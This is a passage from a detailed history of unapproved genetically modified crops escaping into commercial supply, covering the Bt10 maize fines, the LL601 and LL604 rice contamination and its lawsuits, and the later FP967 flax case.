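USDA settled first, in an agreement with Syngenta dated 24 March 2005, two days after the *Nature* article. It announced the $375,000 fine on 8 April. The maximum fine was $500,000, which USDA imposed on another company, Scotts, two years later over its trials of a modified grass. Syngenta also had to sponsor a conference to teach other developers how to keep their breeding stock free of stray genes. It destroyed the remaining Bt10 plants and disposed of the seed under USDA supervision.

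EPA's case lasted until 2006. The agency counted 1,037 illegal sales or distributions of Bt10 seed, seven illegal imports, seven missing import notices and two exports without the required paperwork. The maximum penalty for these 1,053 violations was $6,071,500. EPA cut it by 75 percent, to $1,517,875 (about $1,440 per violation), because Syngenta had reported itself. Syngenta neither admitted nor denied the findings. Hull said the company welcomed the end of a two-year investigation, according to AP's *Syngenta Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million EPA Fine*.

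The size of the discount may indicate how the company discovered the error. EPA's policy waives this part of the penalty if a company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, and cuts it by 75 percent if the company meets every condition except that one. A tip from a seed manufacturer would fit the smaller discount.

The two fines totaled about $1.9 million for a lapse of four seasons, or roughly $470,000 a season. Syngenta made a net profit of $460 million in 2004, so it earned that amount in about a day and a half. EPA based its fine on the number of transactions rather than the number of years. Any sales in 2001 added nothing to the fines, and neither agency fined anyone for the three months in which the public and importing countries did not know about the mistake.

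There is still a good case for the discount. In December 2004 regulators had no test for Bt10 and no reason to look for it, so they depended on Syngenta to come forward. A company that expects the full penalty has less reason to report itself. But the fine was also supposed to make seed companies more careful, and Syngenta soon had another lapse. In December 2006, according to USDA, it failed to contain or destroy 29 pounds of a different regulated maize seed, which was then misidentified and spilled in transit. Syngenta paid $13,125 to settle that case.

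## How LL601 rice reached the export crop, 2006–2007

Syngenta had unknowingly sold seed containing Bt10, but nobody ever sold LL601. This long-grain rice, which survives the weedkiller glufosinate, grew only in field trials, the last in 2001. It was discovered after a French customer complained in January 2006 of genetically modified material in American rice.

### Why the developer never applied for approval

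*Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) reports that the trials began in December 1998 at a University of Puerto Rico research station and continued in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas. The developer was the business that owned StarLink and later became part of Bayer. According to APHIS, it ran the trials under nine notifications, a less demanding alternative to permits.

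LL601 contains a bacterial gene for PAT, the protein that also protects Bt10 and Bt11 maize from glufosinate. The company had put the same gene into two related rice lines, LL06 and LL62, and USDA cleared both for planting in 1999. The company never sold either, because growers did not want a rice that Japan and the European Union had not approved. It therefore had little reason to seek approval for LL601, and Bayer told USDA in 2006 that it had not filed a petition because it had no plans to market the rice.

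Gunther reported in *Fortune* in 2007 that the StarLink taco shell recalls led Aventis to halt its rice experiments in 2001 and have a Texas farmer bury five million pounds of modified rice. A former executive told him the company "didn't want to take any chances". The buried rice was a different modified line from LL601, which had probably already got into a conventional variety in Louisiana.

### From the first complaint to the announcement

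The French customer had bought its rice from Riceland Foods, a large farmers' cooperative in Arkansas. The most detailed account of what followed is an interview with Riceland's lawyer, Barry Deacon, in Delta Farm Press' *GM rice case Riceland wins big*. Deacon had an interest in showing that Riceland acted properly, but his dates for June and July agree with other accounts.

Riceland could not test for modified DNA, so it sent samples to GeneScan, which had provided the Bt10 test. Some were positive and some negative. GeneScan doubted that the rice itself was modified and later suspected contact with modified cotton. In May, Riceland took 43 samples from about 25 of its sites, and 17 were positive. Riceland approached Bayer on 9 June. On 31 July, Bayer identified the event as LL601 and told Riceland and the USDA. The USDA told the public on 18 August.

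| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Last field trial to first complaint | 2001 to January 2006 | over 4 years |
| First complaint to Riceland's approach to Bayer | January to 9 June 2006 | 129 to 159 days |
| Riceland's approach to Bayer's identification | 9 June to 31 July | 52 days |
| Bayer's notice to USDA to public announcement | 31 July to 18 August | 18 days |
| First complaint to public announcement | January to 18 August | 199 to 229 days |

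The low concentration of modified grains can explain the mixed results. Gunther estimates that a one-pound bag of American rice, about 29,000 grains, contained perhaps 10 to 15 modified ones. If every Riceland site had held rice with 12 modified grains in 29,000, about two-thirds of 1,000-grain samples would still have contained none. Some sites may also have held only clean varieties. Milling then mixed the rice further. Arkansas's agriculture secretary said tests had found LL601 in virtually all the milled long-grain rice examined, according to *USDA to Rubber Stamp Contamination of Food with Illegal Genetically Engineered Rice*, a release from the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group.

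USDA took 18 days to go public, and the US authorities informed the European Commission the same evening. With Bt10, the notice to the Commission had taken 97 days. Endres and Gardner are probably wrong that USDA had approved a test for LL601 before the announcement. *Statement by James Link* (Link, 2006) dates USDA's verification of Bayer's two DNA tests to 24 August, six days after the announcement. Until then, exporters had no officially verified way to show that a cargo was clean. USDA verified a ten-minute strip test on 1 September, according to a Reuters report in GMWatch's *4th lawsuit and testing concerns over gm rice scandal* (2006).

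The five months before Riceland approached Bayer mattered more to farmers, because they sowed the 2006 crop then. *Rice Trial Opens In Arkansas* reports that farmers later claimed in court that Bayer had known since January. Deacon said Bayer learned in June, and argued that an earlier warning would not have helped farmers choose seed. Riceland did not trace the problem to a single variety, Cheniere, until it tested seed in July.

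That answers the farmers' complaint about planting, but not whether Riceland should have warned its other customers. According to Bayer, Riceland went on selling rice to Europe until August. Deacon said in defence that a false alarm could have hurt the market as badly as a true one.

### USDA's investigation

USDA began investigating on 1 August 2006 and reported 14 months later. Its staff spent more than 8,500 hours on the case, visited over 45 places in 11 states and Puerto Rico, and tested 396 samples of 57 rice varieties, according to USDA (2007). They found LL601 only in Cheniere, a long-grain variety from Louisiana State University (LSU).

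*미국, 유전자변형 쌀 조사결과 발표* (Kim (김)), a Korean-language summary of the investigators' report, describes a first round of 233 samples from six states. All seven samples of Cheniere seed from 2003 came from LSU and contained LL601. This was foundation seed, so the contamination had spread with the seed.

The investigators then looked for a place where the two rices could have come into contact. The developer had inserted LL601 into another variety, Cocodrie, and grown it at 44 sites. At LSU's research station in Crowley, Louisiana, it grew during the same seasons as Cheniere. The plots were 210 feet apart in 1999, 3,000 feet in 2000 and 165 feet in 2001.

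Those distances were generous by the standards of the time. USDA recommended at least 10 feet around a trial, and the company's contract with LSU required 30. Steve Linscombe, who ran the station, told Gunther that he had left at least 120 feet. Pollen may have travelled further than anyone expected, although rice mostly fertilizes itself. Workers may also have mixed the grain by accident. A lawyer for Arkansas farmers told a jury that the station had used the same people and equipment for both kinds of rice. It is less likely that LL601 sprouted from spilled seed among the Cheniere, because Cheniere never grew on a plot that had held LL601.

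No one had kept Cheniere seed from 1999 to 2002, which could have shown investigators the year LL601 first appeared. The seed might also have helped them distinguish the two routes, since a stray grain would grow into a pure Cocodrie plant, while pollen would produce a cross between Cocodrie and Cheniere. *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends* (Weiss, 2007) reports that there were also no maps of some plots and no records of whether workers had cleaned machinery between batches. Nobody had broken a rule by losing or discarding these documents.

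USDA took no action against Bayer. It could show that LL601 and Cheniere had grown near each other, but not that a rule violation had caused them to mix. Investigators found seven breaches of the rules for modified crop trials, such as planting outside the permitted dates or destroying a crop late. All dated from 2000 to 2002, and the five-year limit for penalties had expired by the time USDA reported. Any breach after 1 August 2001 was still within the limit when the investigation opened, so a shorter investigation might have allowed USDA to seek penalties in some cases.

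Bayer said it was pleased that USDA had finished "without concluding that Bayer CropScience violated any legal requirement". That was accurate, but USDA could hardly have cleared the company without the records and seed. Deacon thought USDA lacked the staff for such a case and said Bayer had to hand over three to four million documents in the later lawsuits. USDA said it was considering mandatory record-keeping and wider gaps between modified rice and seed plots.

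### The second contaminated variety

On 24 November 2006 APHIS announced that 2003 Cheniere was the only foundation seed to test positive for LL601. According to the statement, republished by SeedQuest, the tests had a detection limit of 0.01 to 0.06 percent, depending on sample size. Gunther's figure of 10 to 15 grains in a pound of rice equals 0.03 to 0.05 percent, so the least sensitive tests could have missed seed as contaminated as the rice in shops.

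Testing also focused on LL601. USDA had verified two DNA methods, one that detects a sequence found in Bayer's modified rice generally and one that detects only LL601. A seed lot containing a different Bayer event would pass the second test. When Arkansas began testing seed for the general sequence before the 2007 planting, more than 30 percent of its samples of another popular variety, Clearfield 131 (CL131), were positive.

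CL131 came from BASF, a competitor of Bayer. It had been conventionally bred to tolerate a different weedkiller, and nobody had marketed it as genetically modified. Tests first found the event LL62 in it, which was lawful in the United States. Further tests pointed to a second event, and in early March 2007 APHIS ordered distributors to hold the seed. Later that month APHIS identified the second event as LL604, another unapproved rice from Bayer's trials, as FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination* (2007) reported. Kim dates the hold to May, but APHIS's statement and the news reports place it in March.

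LL604's route was even harder to trace than LL601's. LL604 and CL131 had both grown at Crowley, but at different times, which ruled out direct cross-pollination. CL131 had not grown on plots that had held LL604, so leftover plants were an unlikely source. Investigators thought someone might have mixed CL131 with seed containing LL62 and LL604. LSU's CL131 seed tested positive for LL62 but not for LL604, which may have been too scarce to detect. In USDA's own tests, the only sample positive for LL604 came from a Texas farm where nobody had grown it.

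### The import controls

The European Commission took emergency measures under a general food-safety law on 23 August 2006, five days after the US announcement. With Bt10, it had taken 27 days to act after the American notice. The Commission said it moved quickly because nobody knew how far the contamination extended (European Commission, 2006). It then adopted longer-term measures in the *Commission Decision of 5 September 2006 on emergency measures* (2006), which required exporters to have American long-grain rice tested for LL601 and importers to destroy or return any that contained it.

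*Gene-Altered Profit-Killer* (Weiss, 2006) reports that shops in Germany, Switzerland and France took American rice off their shelves, and that at least one ship was in quarantine at Rotterdam a month after the announcement. Other countries imposed their own rules. The table combines news and legal accounts, including *Arkansas Supreme Court Affirms Multi-Million Dollar Judgment in GMO Rice Case* (Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation), with a list that Greenpeace (2018) took from the farmers' lawsuit.

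| Importer | Response |
|---|---|
| European Union | Compulsory testing, August 2006 to June 2010 |
| Japan | Ban on American long-grain rice |
| Russia | Ban on American long-grain rice |
| Philippines | Testing requirement; trade stopped |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Testing requirement |
| Mexico | Testing or a certificate that the rice was unmodified |
| Canada | Border testing from October 2006, suspended by September 2007 |

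The plaintiffs, who were seeking compensation, claimed in their lawsuit that 63 percent of exports were affected. Their figure counts complete bans and requests for a test equally. Canada's measure, for example, did little harm. Its inspectors found no LL601 and had stopped looking for it by September 2007, according to CFIA's *Update on Importer Restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007).

In October 2007 American officials were still in Brussels trying to agree on tests that would let trade resume. The Commission set out a sampling and testing protocol in *Commission Decision of 26 February 2008 amending Decision 2006/601/EC* (2008) and repealed the controls on 8 June 2010. The controls had lasted three years and nine months, about twice as long as those on Bt10. European buyers were slow to return, and Deacon said in 2011 that the European market was still almost shut.

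Europe bought 198,000 tons of American long-grain rice in 2005, worth $67 million, according to the Center for Food Safety's *USDA Report on Biotech Rice Reaffirms Agency's Do-Nothing Approach*. Weiss's report of October 2007 put the lost trade with Europe and Russia at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Russia bought several times as much as Europe, or the larger figure includes losses from lower prices elsewhere.

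### Removing the seed

US agencies did not seek a recall because FDA had concluded that the traces posed no safety concern. USDA officials said the contaminated rice would not be destroyed, according to GMWatch's *USDA and FDA unaware of identity, location or number of contaminated products* (2006). Americans ate most of the rice that was not exported, and the clean-up focused on the next crop.

The USA Rice Federation, an industry group, drew up the plan. It recommended that nobody sell Cheniere seed in 2007 and that seed companies use a standard test for Bayer's trait. Mills and elevators would also test random deliveries and ask farmers for certificates showing that their seed was clean. Arkansas, which grows more than half of American long-grain rice, turned the main parts into law. It required seed testing and banned CL131 and any Cheniere descended from contaminated foundation seed.

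This was expensive for people who had done nothing wrong. A rice specialist at the University of Arkansas told Gunther that about 40 percent of the state's rice land would have been planted with one of the two varieties in 2007. He expected farmers to plant 1.2 million acres of rice, so they had to find other seed at short notice or grow another crop on nearly half a million acres. Seed growers had to seal their bins, and one was eventually allowed to sell his stock as food, at a loss. BASF lost an estimated $15 million on CL131.

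Still, withdrawing the seed could keep modified grains out of later harvests, which a recall could not. Destroying a bag of milled rice removes only the 10 to 15 modified grains inside. In the earlier example, one kilogram of foundation seed became 512 tonnes of farmers' rice, which would contain more than 13 million modified grains at a rate of 12 per 29,000. If growers had gone back to the same seed, the next year's harvest would have contained as many.

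A recall works at once, whereas the seed plan could not improve a harvest before autumn 2007, because the 2006 crop was already in the fields when USDA made its announcement. If LL601 had been dangerous, a year would have been far too long to wait, and the authorities would have needed both a recall and the seed plan. StarLink had required both, and it had got into many companies' seed. Rice was easier because, as far as anyone could tell, only two varieties were contaminated, although together they made up a large part of the crop.

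In a December 2007 statement carried by SeedQuest, the federation extended the plan to the 2008 crop to remove what it called the "vestiges" of Bayer's traits. Arkansas also kept its tests and bans. Even so, a seed lot with 0.01 percent contamination, the lowest level USDA could detect, would contain about one modified grain in every 10,000.

### Approval after the discovery

According to APHIS (2006), Bayer asked USDA to deregulate LL601 on the day of the announcement, although it had said it would never sell the rice. Bayer used a shorter process for events that resemble ones already cleared, citing LL06 and LL62 as the cleared events. USDA published a favourable preliminary decision three weeks later and granted the request on 24 November, 98 days after Bayer filed it.

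The evidence that LL601 was safe was strong. It contained the same added protein as the two rices USDA had already cleared, and USDA had also cleared maize, oilseed rape and soybeans that make the protein. FDA had evaluated the protein several times. Bayer CropScience's *LLRICE601 USDA Extension Petition* asked USDA only to find that the rice was not a plant pest, and there was no sign that it was.

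Nearly 16,000 people and organizations commented, and only 354 supported the request. Some objected on health or pesticide grounds, but others objected to the timing, as APHIS noted in its response. The Center for Food Safety argued that deregulation exists to clear a crop for sale, so USDA should not consider a crop that nobody intended to sell. Critics also suspected that Bayer wanted approval to limit its liability. If a company can let a trial crop escape and then have it cleared within months, it has less reason to contain the next one.

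USDA had a good legal answer to this. If the rice was not a plant pest, the department could not refuse the request as a punishment. Any punishment would have to come from the investigation, which had only just begun and eventually led to none. Bayer still faced lawsuits after the approval. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the law had not allowed even traces of regulated rice in the commercial supply, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation* (2009), and Bayer later agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims.

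It is harder to show that the approval was necessary. USDA did not deregulate LL604 during the investigation, yet it let mills process existing harvests of CL131 while forbidding farmers to plant more. It could presumably have done the same with LL601. By deregulating LL601 instead, it gave up its power to stop farmers from planting contaminated Cheniere in 2007 and left that job to the industry and the states.

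Deregulation did not help exporters either. No country had approved LL601 before, and now only the United States had, so importers with zero tolerance still treated it as illegal. Bayer would have needed separate approval in each market for a product it did not intend to sell. Even those approvals might not have satisfied customers who wanted no genetically modified rice.

Exporters wanted an official assurance that American rice was not genetically modified. According to Cummings of the USA Rice Federation, USDA stopped providing its standard statement to that effect after the discovery and took eight years to restore it. The restored statement says that no modified rice varieties are "for sale or in commercial production" in the United States. Cummings presents this as proof that the seed plan worked, but the statement covers only commercial varieties and does not rule out traces of modified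 rice.

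## The rice lawsuits and the $750 million settlement, 2006–2011

USDA never penalized Bayer over LL601, so anyone who had lost money had to sue. Endres and Johnson (2011) report in *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* that rice futures, contracts that set a price for later delivery, fell nearly 14 percent after the announcement of 18 August 2006. Farmers estimated that they lost about $150 million in the first four days. A group in Lonoke County, Arkansas, filed suit on 29 August, before Bayer had told anyone how the rice escaped.

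### What the contamination cost

Four days of futures trading reflected what traders feared, but the eventual loss depended on how long foreign buyers stayed away. Before 2006, the United States exported 52 percent of its long-grain rice. *Bayer CropScience LP v. Schafer* (Goodson, 2011), the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in the Lonoke County case, reports that American rice exports fell by 622,972 tonnes between 2005 and 2008. Some of that fall may have had other causes.

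The broadest estimate of the cost came from Greenpeace, which commissioned it and published it in 2007.

| Loss | Estimate, $ million |
|---|---|
| Cleaning out the supply chain, lost rice revenue and related costs | 199–201 |
| Processors | 88–91 |
| BASF, whose CL131 seed was contaminated | 1–15 |
| Food recalls worldwide | 85–253 |
| Export shipping | 25 |
| Remainder, mainly lost export sales | 343–700 |
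| Total | 741–1,285 |

As with StarLink, adding lost exports to lower prices probably counts some losses twice. On the other hand, the estimate dates from 2007, and European controls lasted until 2010. Greenpeace campaigns against modified crops, and the other detailed figures came from experts the farmers or Bayer had hired for the lawsuits, so none of these estimates is independent.

### Why there was no class action

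About 7,000 growers and other businesses eventually sued, in hundreds of cases, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation* (2016). About 300, with 5,000 plaintiffs, went to federal courts. In December 2006 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Catherine Perry in St. Louis for joint pretrial preparation. A team of lead lawyers took more than 100 depositions, and plaintiffs in state courts could also use the evidence.

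The farmers wanted to sue as a class in each of five states. They proposed that a jury decide how much the contamination had lowered the price of a hundredweight (100 pounds) of rice, and that each farmer's damages be that figure multiplied by the amount he had sold. Perry refused in August 2008 because farmers sold their rice in too many different ways (*In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*, 2008).

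Suppose the futures price falls from $10.00 to $8.60 a hundredweight, and each of three farmers has 10,000 hundredweight to deliver. The first has agreed to take 30 cents below the futures price on the day of delivery, so he gets $8.30 instead of $9.70 and loses $14,000. The second fixed his whole price in June and loses nothing. The third fixed the futures part of his price in June but left open the local adjustment, known as the basis, so he loses money only if his buyer increases the discount. Other farmers sold through cooperatives that averaged their members' prices, or to buyers who ignored the futures market.

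Bayer's experts had made a similar objection. *Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*, by Analysis Group, the consultancy that supported them, describes how they disputed the link between futures prices and what growers received. Perry did think the farmers' formula might be a reasonable basis for a settlement, and three years later the two sides used something like it.

The ruling left Bayer facing 1,200 individual claims, according to *Bayer Avoided Class Actions, Faces 1,200 Rice Suits* (Harris and Fisk, October 2008). Perry scheduled bellwether trials, in which juries would decide a few claims so that both sides could judge what the rest were worth.

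### The verdicts

| Trial | Date | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Missouri farmers, federal court, St. Louis | December 2009 | $2.0 million | None |
| Three Arkansas and Mississippi farmers, federal court, St. Louis | February 2010 | $1.5 million | None |
| Woodruff County, Arkansas, state court | March 2010 | $1 million in total | Included in the total |
| Fourteen farmers and farm businesses, Lonoke County, Arkansas, state court | April 2010 | $5,975,605 | $42 million |
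| Louisiana farmer, federal court, St. Louis | July 2010 | About $500,000 | Not available under Louisiana law |
| Riceland, Arkansas County, Arkansas, state court | 2011 | $11.83 million | $125 million, cut to $1,073,292 |

In the first trial, Ken Bell, who had 6,000 acres of rice in 2006, received $1.95 million, and John Hunter, who had 500, received $53,336, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Two Southeast Missouri farmers awarded in first of bellwether trials*. That is $325 an acre for Bell and $107 for Hunter, who had given up rice after his losses. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the second verdict also included no punitive damages and that about 6,000 growers had filed claims by then.

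The Lonoke County jury was much harsher, awarding the farmers all the compensation they had asked for and $42 million of the $50 million they sought in punitive damages, according to *Bayer Ordered To Pay U.S. Rice Farmers $48M*. Bayer had argued that any losses were small and brief. After the fifth trial, the farmers' lawyer, Don Downing, said that not one juror had sided with the company. Bayer still denied negligence and said it had acted "responsibly and appropriately at all times", according to Technology Networks' *Bayer Loses Fifth Straight Trial Over US Rice Crops*.

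### What counted as enough care

The researcher in Louisiana had planted LL601 much farther from other rice than USDA or Bayer asked, but the first jury still found Bayer negligent. The American Agricultural Law Association's newsletter, *Agricultural Law Update* (2009), lists several questions about Bayer's supervision that Perry considered open: whether the company had checked how close the trials were to foundation seed, whether it had looked for modified rice outside the plots, and whether it had made sure that the station's staff cleaned their boots and equipment, stored the rice properly and kept records.

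In its defence, Bayer could cite a stewardship programme, notebooks of containment instructions and contracts in which the people handling the rice promised to follow them. But the farmers had a memorandum from 2000 in which managers discussed what would happen if the rice spread to ordinary varieties. The managers wrote, "We could make any national newscast," and expected the rice industry to suffer. Jurors in the first trial also heard about StarLink, which had come from the same business.

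Federal rules required developers to keep trial crops from escaping and persisting in the environment, but left the method to them. Perry therefore held that breaking the rules was not automatically negligence, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Partial Summary Judgment Granted in Genetically Modified Rice MDL* (2009). It would have been if the rules had set an exact measure, as a building code does for the height of a stair. Bayer also could not escape liability by showing that it had followed industry practice. Juries had to decide what a careful company would have done.

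### Proving the cause without the route

The farmers had to connect Bayer's trials to the contamination, and the contamination to a lower price.

USDA's failure to find the route did little to weaken the first connection, because DNA tests had identified the rice as Bayer's and Bayer had grown it only in trials. The rice had escaped from those trials whether pollen or a dirty machine had carried it into the seed.

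Bayer wanted to argue that someone else's mistake had broken the chain of causation. Perry did not allow this argument because Bayer had accepted the risk of an escape by planting the rice outdoors and was responsible for ensuring that its chosen testers followed proper procedures. The farmers still had to persuade a jury that Bayer had been careless and that this had caused their loss, but they did not have to prove whether pollen or machinery had spread the rice.

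For the second connection, the Lonoke County farmers relied on an economist, Jay Marsh. He found that Arkansas and world rice prices normally moved together, and used that relationship to estimate what Arkansas prices should have been from August 2006 to July 2008. Actual prices rose over this period, but by less than his model predicted, and he attributed the gap to the contamination. He estimated future losses by doubling the past ones and adjusting for each farmer's planting plans.

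Bayer objected to the doubling, but the Arkansas Supreme Court replied that the company had been free to challenge it before the jury and had done so through its own expert. The estimate of past losses may also have been flawed, because world rice prices soared in early 2008, when several Asian countries restricted exports, and American prices might have lagged behind even without LL601.

### The economic loss rule

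Like Aventis in the StarLink case, Bayer argued that the economic loss rule barred the claims. Perry disagreed, because the farmers alleged damage to their rice, land and equipment, none of which they had bought from Bayer.

This was more generous to farmers than the StarLink ruling. Moran had barred suits by farmers who bought contaminated seed, since they could have asked the seller for a guarantee. The rice farmers had also bought contaminated seed, but Perry let them sue because Bayer had not sold it to them. She also accepted that rice could count as damaged solely because foreign markets had not approved it. But she dismissed the public nuisance claim, while Moran had let a similar claim proceed.

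In the Lonoke County case, the Arkansas Supreme Court found enough physical damage that it did not need to decide whether the rule applied to negligence. One expert had testified that 0.06 percent of Cheniere was contaminated, and a farmer said that at that rate a combine would hit a modified plant every two feet. Another farmer described cleaning his equipment. The farmers had not asked for money for this physical harm, but it allowed them to recover the much larger loss from lower prices. Moran had left open how much of such a loss farmers could claim.

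### The appeal over punitive damages

Arkansas law limited punitive damages for each plaintiff to $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was greater, up to $1 million. Adjusted for inflation, the limit would have reduced the $42 million to about $10 million. The trial judge refused to apply the limit.

In December 2011 the state's Supreme Court agreed with him. The Arkansas constitution forbids the legislature to limit what people can recover for injuries to themselves or their property, except in claims between workers and employers, and the court held that this covered punitive damages too. It also rejected Bayer's argument that a company that has taken some precautions cannot owe punitive damages. Bayer could owe them if it knew or should have known that its conduct would probably cause harm, and recklessly carried on.

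The court never decided whether $42 million, seven times the compensation, was too much. Bayer raised that objection after the trial, but it failed automatically when the judge did not rule within 30 days. The company's notices of appeal mentioned only the original judgment, so the justices refused to consider the point. The award is therefore weak evidence of what an appeal court would consider a fair punishment for this kind of lapse.

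### The settlement

Bayer had agreed to settle with the farmers five months before that decision. The agreement of July 2011 offered up to $750 million to growers of long-grain rice, whether or not they had sued, and divided the money into three pools:

- The first paid for market losses at a set amount per acre. Anyone who had planted rice between 2006 and 2010 could claim, using a standard government form that recorded the acreage.
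- The second was for growers who had planted the contaminated varieties and had then left fields empty, switched to less valuable crops or cleaned their equipment. They needed receipts for the seed, according to Agri Marketing.
- The third was for farmers who believed they had lost more, and it required more evidence.

Bayer could withdraw from the settlement unless the farmers who joined represented at least 85 percent of the rice acreage planted from 2006 to 2009. This condition protected the company from paying $750 million and still having to fight thousands of cases.

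Farmers planted roughly 2.3 million acres of long-grain rice a year. If every acre had qualified and all the money had gone to the first pool, farmers would have received about $65 an acre for each year, or $325 for all five. That matches what the jury gave Bell for each of his 2006 acres. The first pool must have paid less, because some of the money went to the other two, but the settlement still seems generous by the standard of the first trial.

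Claimants to the first two pools could also use a seed receipt instead of a laboratory test, because LL601 and LL604 had spread in two named varieties. A test would have been a problem for StarLink farmers, who had probably kept no samples of their grain.

Lawyers received a substantial share of the money. Perry had ordered Bayer to put 11 percent of what farmers recovered in federal cases into a fund to pay for the lead lawyers' work, and clients also owed fees to their own lawyers. The lead team asked for $51.5 million for more than 107,000 hours, Courthouse News reported, or about $480 an hour. Farmers who had sued only in state courts benefited from the same evidence but paid nothing into the fund, because Perry had no power over people who were not parties in her court.

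### Mills, exporters and foreign buyers

The settlement did not cover the businesses that dried, milled and exported rice. A European buyer that had to withdraw rice could sue the American mill for breach of contract, and the mill could try to recover the money from Bayer. Rickmers, a German importer, sued an American growers' cooperative. According to Perry's order in *Westmill Foods v. Riviana Foods*, Westmill Foods sued several American mills, and one of the mills asked to add Bayer's foreign companies to the case. Bayer objected that the request was too late.

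In October 2011 Perry let several mills, dryers and exporters take their negligence claims to trial. Bayer employees had testified that they knew the rice might escape and that an escape would damage the European market, and company representatives had discussed the danger with mills, so harm to the mills was foreseeable. But some mills, unlike most farmers, had assured European customers, without testing their rice, that it was free of modified material. Perry said in her order in *Texana Rice Mill v. Bayer CropScience* that a jury could reduce those mills' damages for that.

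Farmers named the Riceland cooperative as a defendant in more than 200 cases, and it sued Bayer in turn. In 2011 an Arkansas jury awarded Riceland $136.83 million but found it 30 percent at fault. The trial judge applied the state's limit on punitive damages, cutting them from $125 million to about $1.1 million. When the Arkansas Supreme Court struck down the limit, Riceland asked for the full sum again, and Bayer argued that Riceland's own fault barred it from recovering anything. They settled for $92 million before the court decided the appeal. Bayer also agreed to cover any other LL601 claims against Riceland, including those from foreign buyers.

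### Does liability prevent escapes?

Endres and Johnson concluded from the StarLink and rice settlements that developers would have to pay for market losses when their regulated crops mixed with ordinary ones, and advised companies to take precautions. The amounts support their conclusion. If farmers claimed the full $750 million, Bayer paid $842 million including Riceland's $92 million, before any other settlements. In contrast, the fines for Bt10 came to $1.9 million, and there was no fine for LL601.

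Better containment would almost certainly have been cheaper. If separate machinery, wider gaps and stored seed samples had cost $20,000 a year at each of the 44 sites where LL601 grew in the Cocodrie variety, the total over three years would have been $2.6 million, or about 0.3 percent of $842 million. The spending would have paid for itself if it reduced the chance of such an escape by a third of a percentage point. The $20,000 is an assumption, but at ten times that amount the precautions would have had to lower the risk by only about three percentage points.

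A company makes that calculation only if it expects to be caught and to pay. LL601 probably escaped between 1999 and 2001, and the settlement came a decade later. By then Bayer had bought the business from Aventis, so the managers who decided how carefully to run the trials had worked for a different owner from the one that paid. The StarLink recalls led Aventis to stop its rice experiments in 2001, but that was too late to keep LL601 out of the seed.

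The verdicts also gave developers little guidance on how to prevent another escape. Juries found Bayer negligent without having to say which precaution would have been enough, and the researcher's generous planting distances had not protected the company from liability. Developers learned that an escape could be ruinously expensive, which gave them a reason to run fewer trials as well as safer ones.

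The settlement also did not make every company wait for foreign approval. Syngenta went on selling MIR162 maize, which American regulators had cleared but China had not. When China turned shipments away, the estimated market loss was between $1 billion and $2.9 billion, according to farmdoc daily. The threat of paying for lost exports had not been enough to keep MIR162 off the market, though this is not a direct test of deterrence, because Syngenta sold the maize lawfully, whereas Bayer had let an unapproved crop escape.

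The main drawback for the farmers was that they waited almost five years for a settlement. Hunter had stopped growing rice before the first verdict. They were also lucky that the defendant was large enough to pay. Harris and Fisk reported that a $1 billion payout would equal 16 percent of Bayer's net income for 2007. A small seed company that had run the same trials could have lost every case and gone bankrupt, leaving most of the farmers unpaid. A developer that has no insurance and has not set money aside before planting can lose no more than it owns, however much damage an escape would do.

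## Later escapes and the rules they changed, 2008–2026

In early 2008 Dow AgroSciences told US agencies that some of its commercial maize seed contained traces of Event 32, an unapproved maize closely related to one it was allowed to sell. The case resembled Bt10, except that Dow's own testing had caught the mistake. A year later, European laboratories began finding a modified flax that had been taken off the Canadian seed market in 2001.

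### The flax that came back

FP967, also called CDC Triffid, is a flax that breeders in Saskatchewan modified to tolerate a family of weedkillers. Canada approved it for feed and planting in 1996 and for food in 1998. But the flax industry feared losing its European customers if farmers grew it, and Canada deregistered the variety in 2001.

Accounts differ on whether the transgenic flax ever reached the market. A 2026 review, *Genetic transformation and genome editing of flax (Linum usitatissimum L.)*, calls it the only transgenic flax ever commercialized. The *Sampling and Testing Protocol for Canadian Flaxseed Exported to the European Union* (2018) says it was never released for commercial production. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Achtung Gen-food!*, growers planted small quantities in the 1990s to produce seed. Those plantings were evidently enough for it to get into other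 varieties.

The date of discovery is also unclear. *Genetics, structure, and prevalence of FP967 (CDC Triffid) T-DNA in flax* (Young, Hammerlindl and colleagues, 2015) dates the first detection to April 2009, in two shipments of 5,000 tonnes each, but the export protocol gives July. Grainews' *Deregistered Canadian GM flax pops up in Europe* (2009) reported that the first public alert came in September, after a German company checked its cereal and bakery products. A month later the EU's food alert system listed 11 confirmed or suspected cases, according to Country Guide's *More Triffid flax found, suspected overseas* (2009). Shipments to Japan and Brazil also tested positive.

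Europe, which had been buying most of Canada's flax, suspended imports, and prices fell by a third within weeks. Unlike LL601 in 2006, FP967 had passed a food safety review in its home country, so this was low-level presence in the strict sense. That made no difference in Europe, where no authority had approved any modified flax.

### Testing flax down to one seed in a million

Canada and the European Union agreed on a testing protocol for flax within two months of the first alert (Canadian Cattlemen, *Canada, EU endorse GM flaxseed protocol*, 2009). Under the 2018 version, grain companies keep a sample of every farmer's delivery for at least six months. They test the flax in batches of up to five railcars, store what passes in sealed silos at the port, and test each silo again. For the silo test, a laboratory takes four subsamples of 60 grams each, or about 10,000 seeds. If any subsample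 tests positive, the flax in that silo cannot go to Europe.

Young and colleagues cite estimates that FP967 made up 0.004 percent of Canadian flax in the 2009 and 2010 crops and 0.0001 percent in those of 2012 and 2013. If a laboratory always detects a modified seed when the sample contains one, the chances of a positive result are as follows:

| FP967 share of seeds | 950 seeds | 10,000 seeds (one subsample) | 40,000 seeds (full silo test) |
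|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.004% | 4% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

One silo in five would have passed at the earlier level. At the later level, only one seed in a million was modified, but one silo in 25 would still have failed. A 5,000-tonne cargo at that later level would contain about 830,000 modified seeds, even if every silo had passed.

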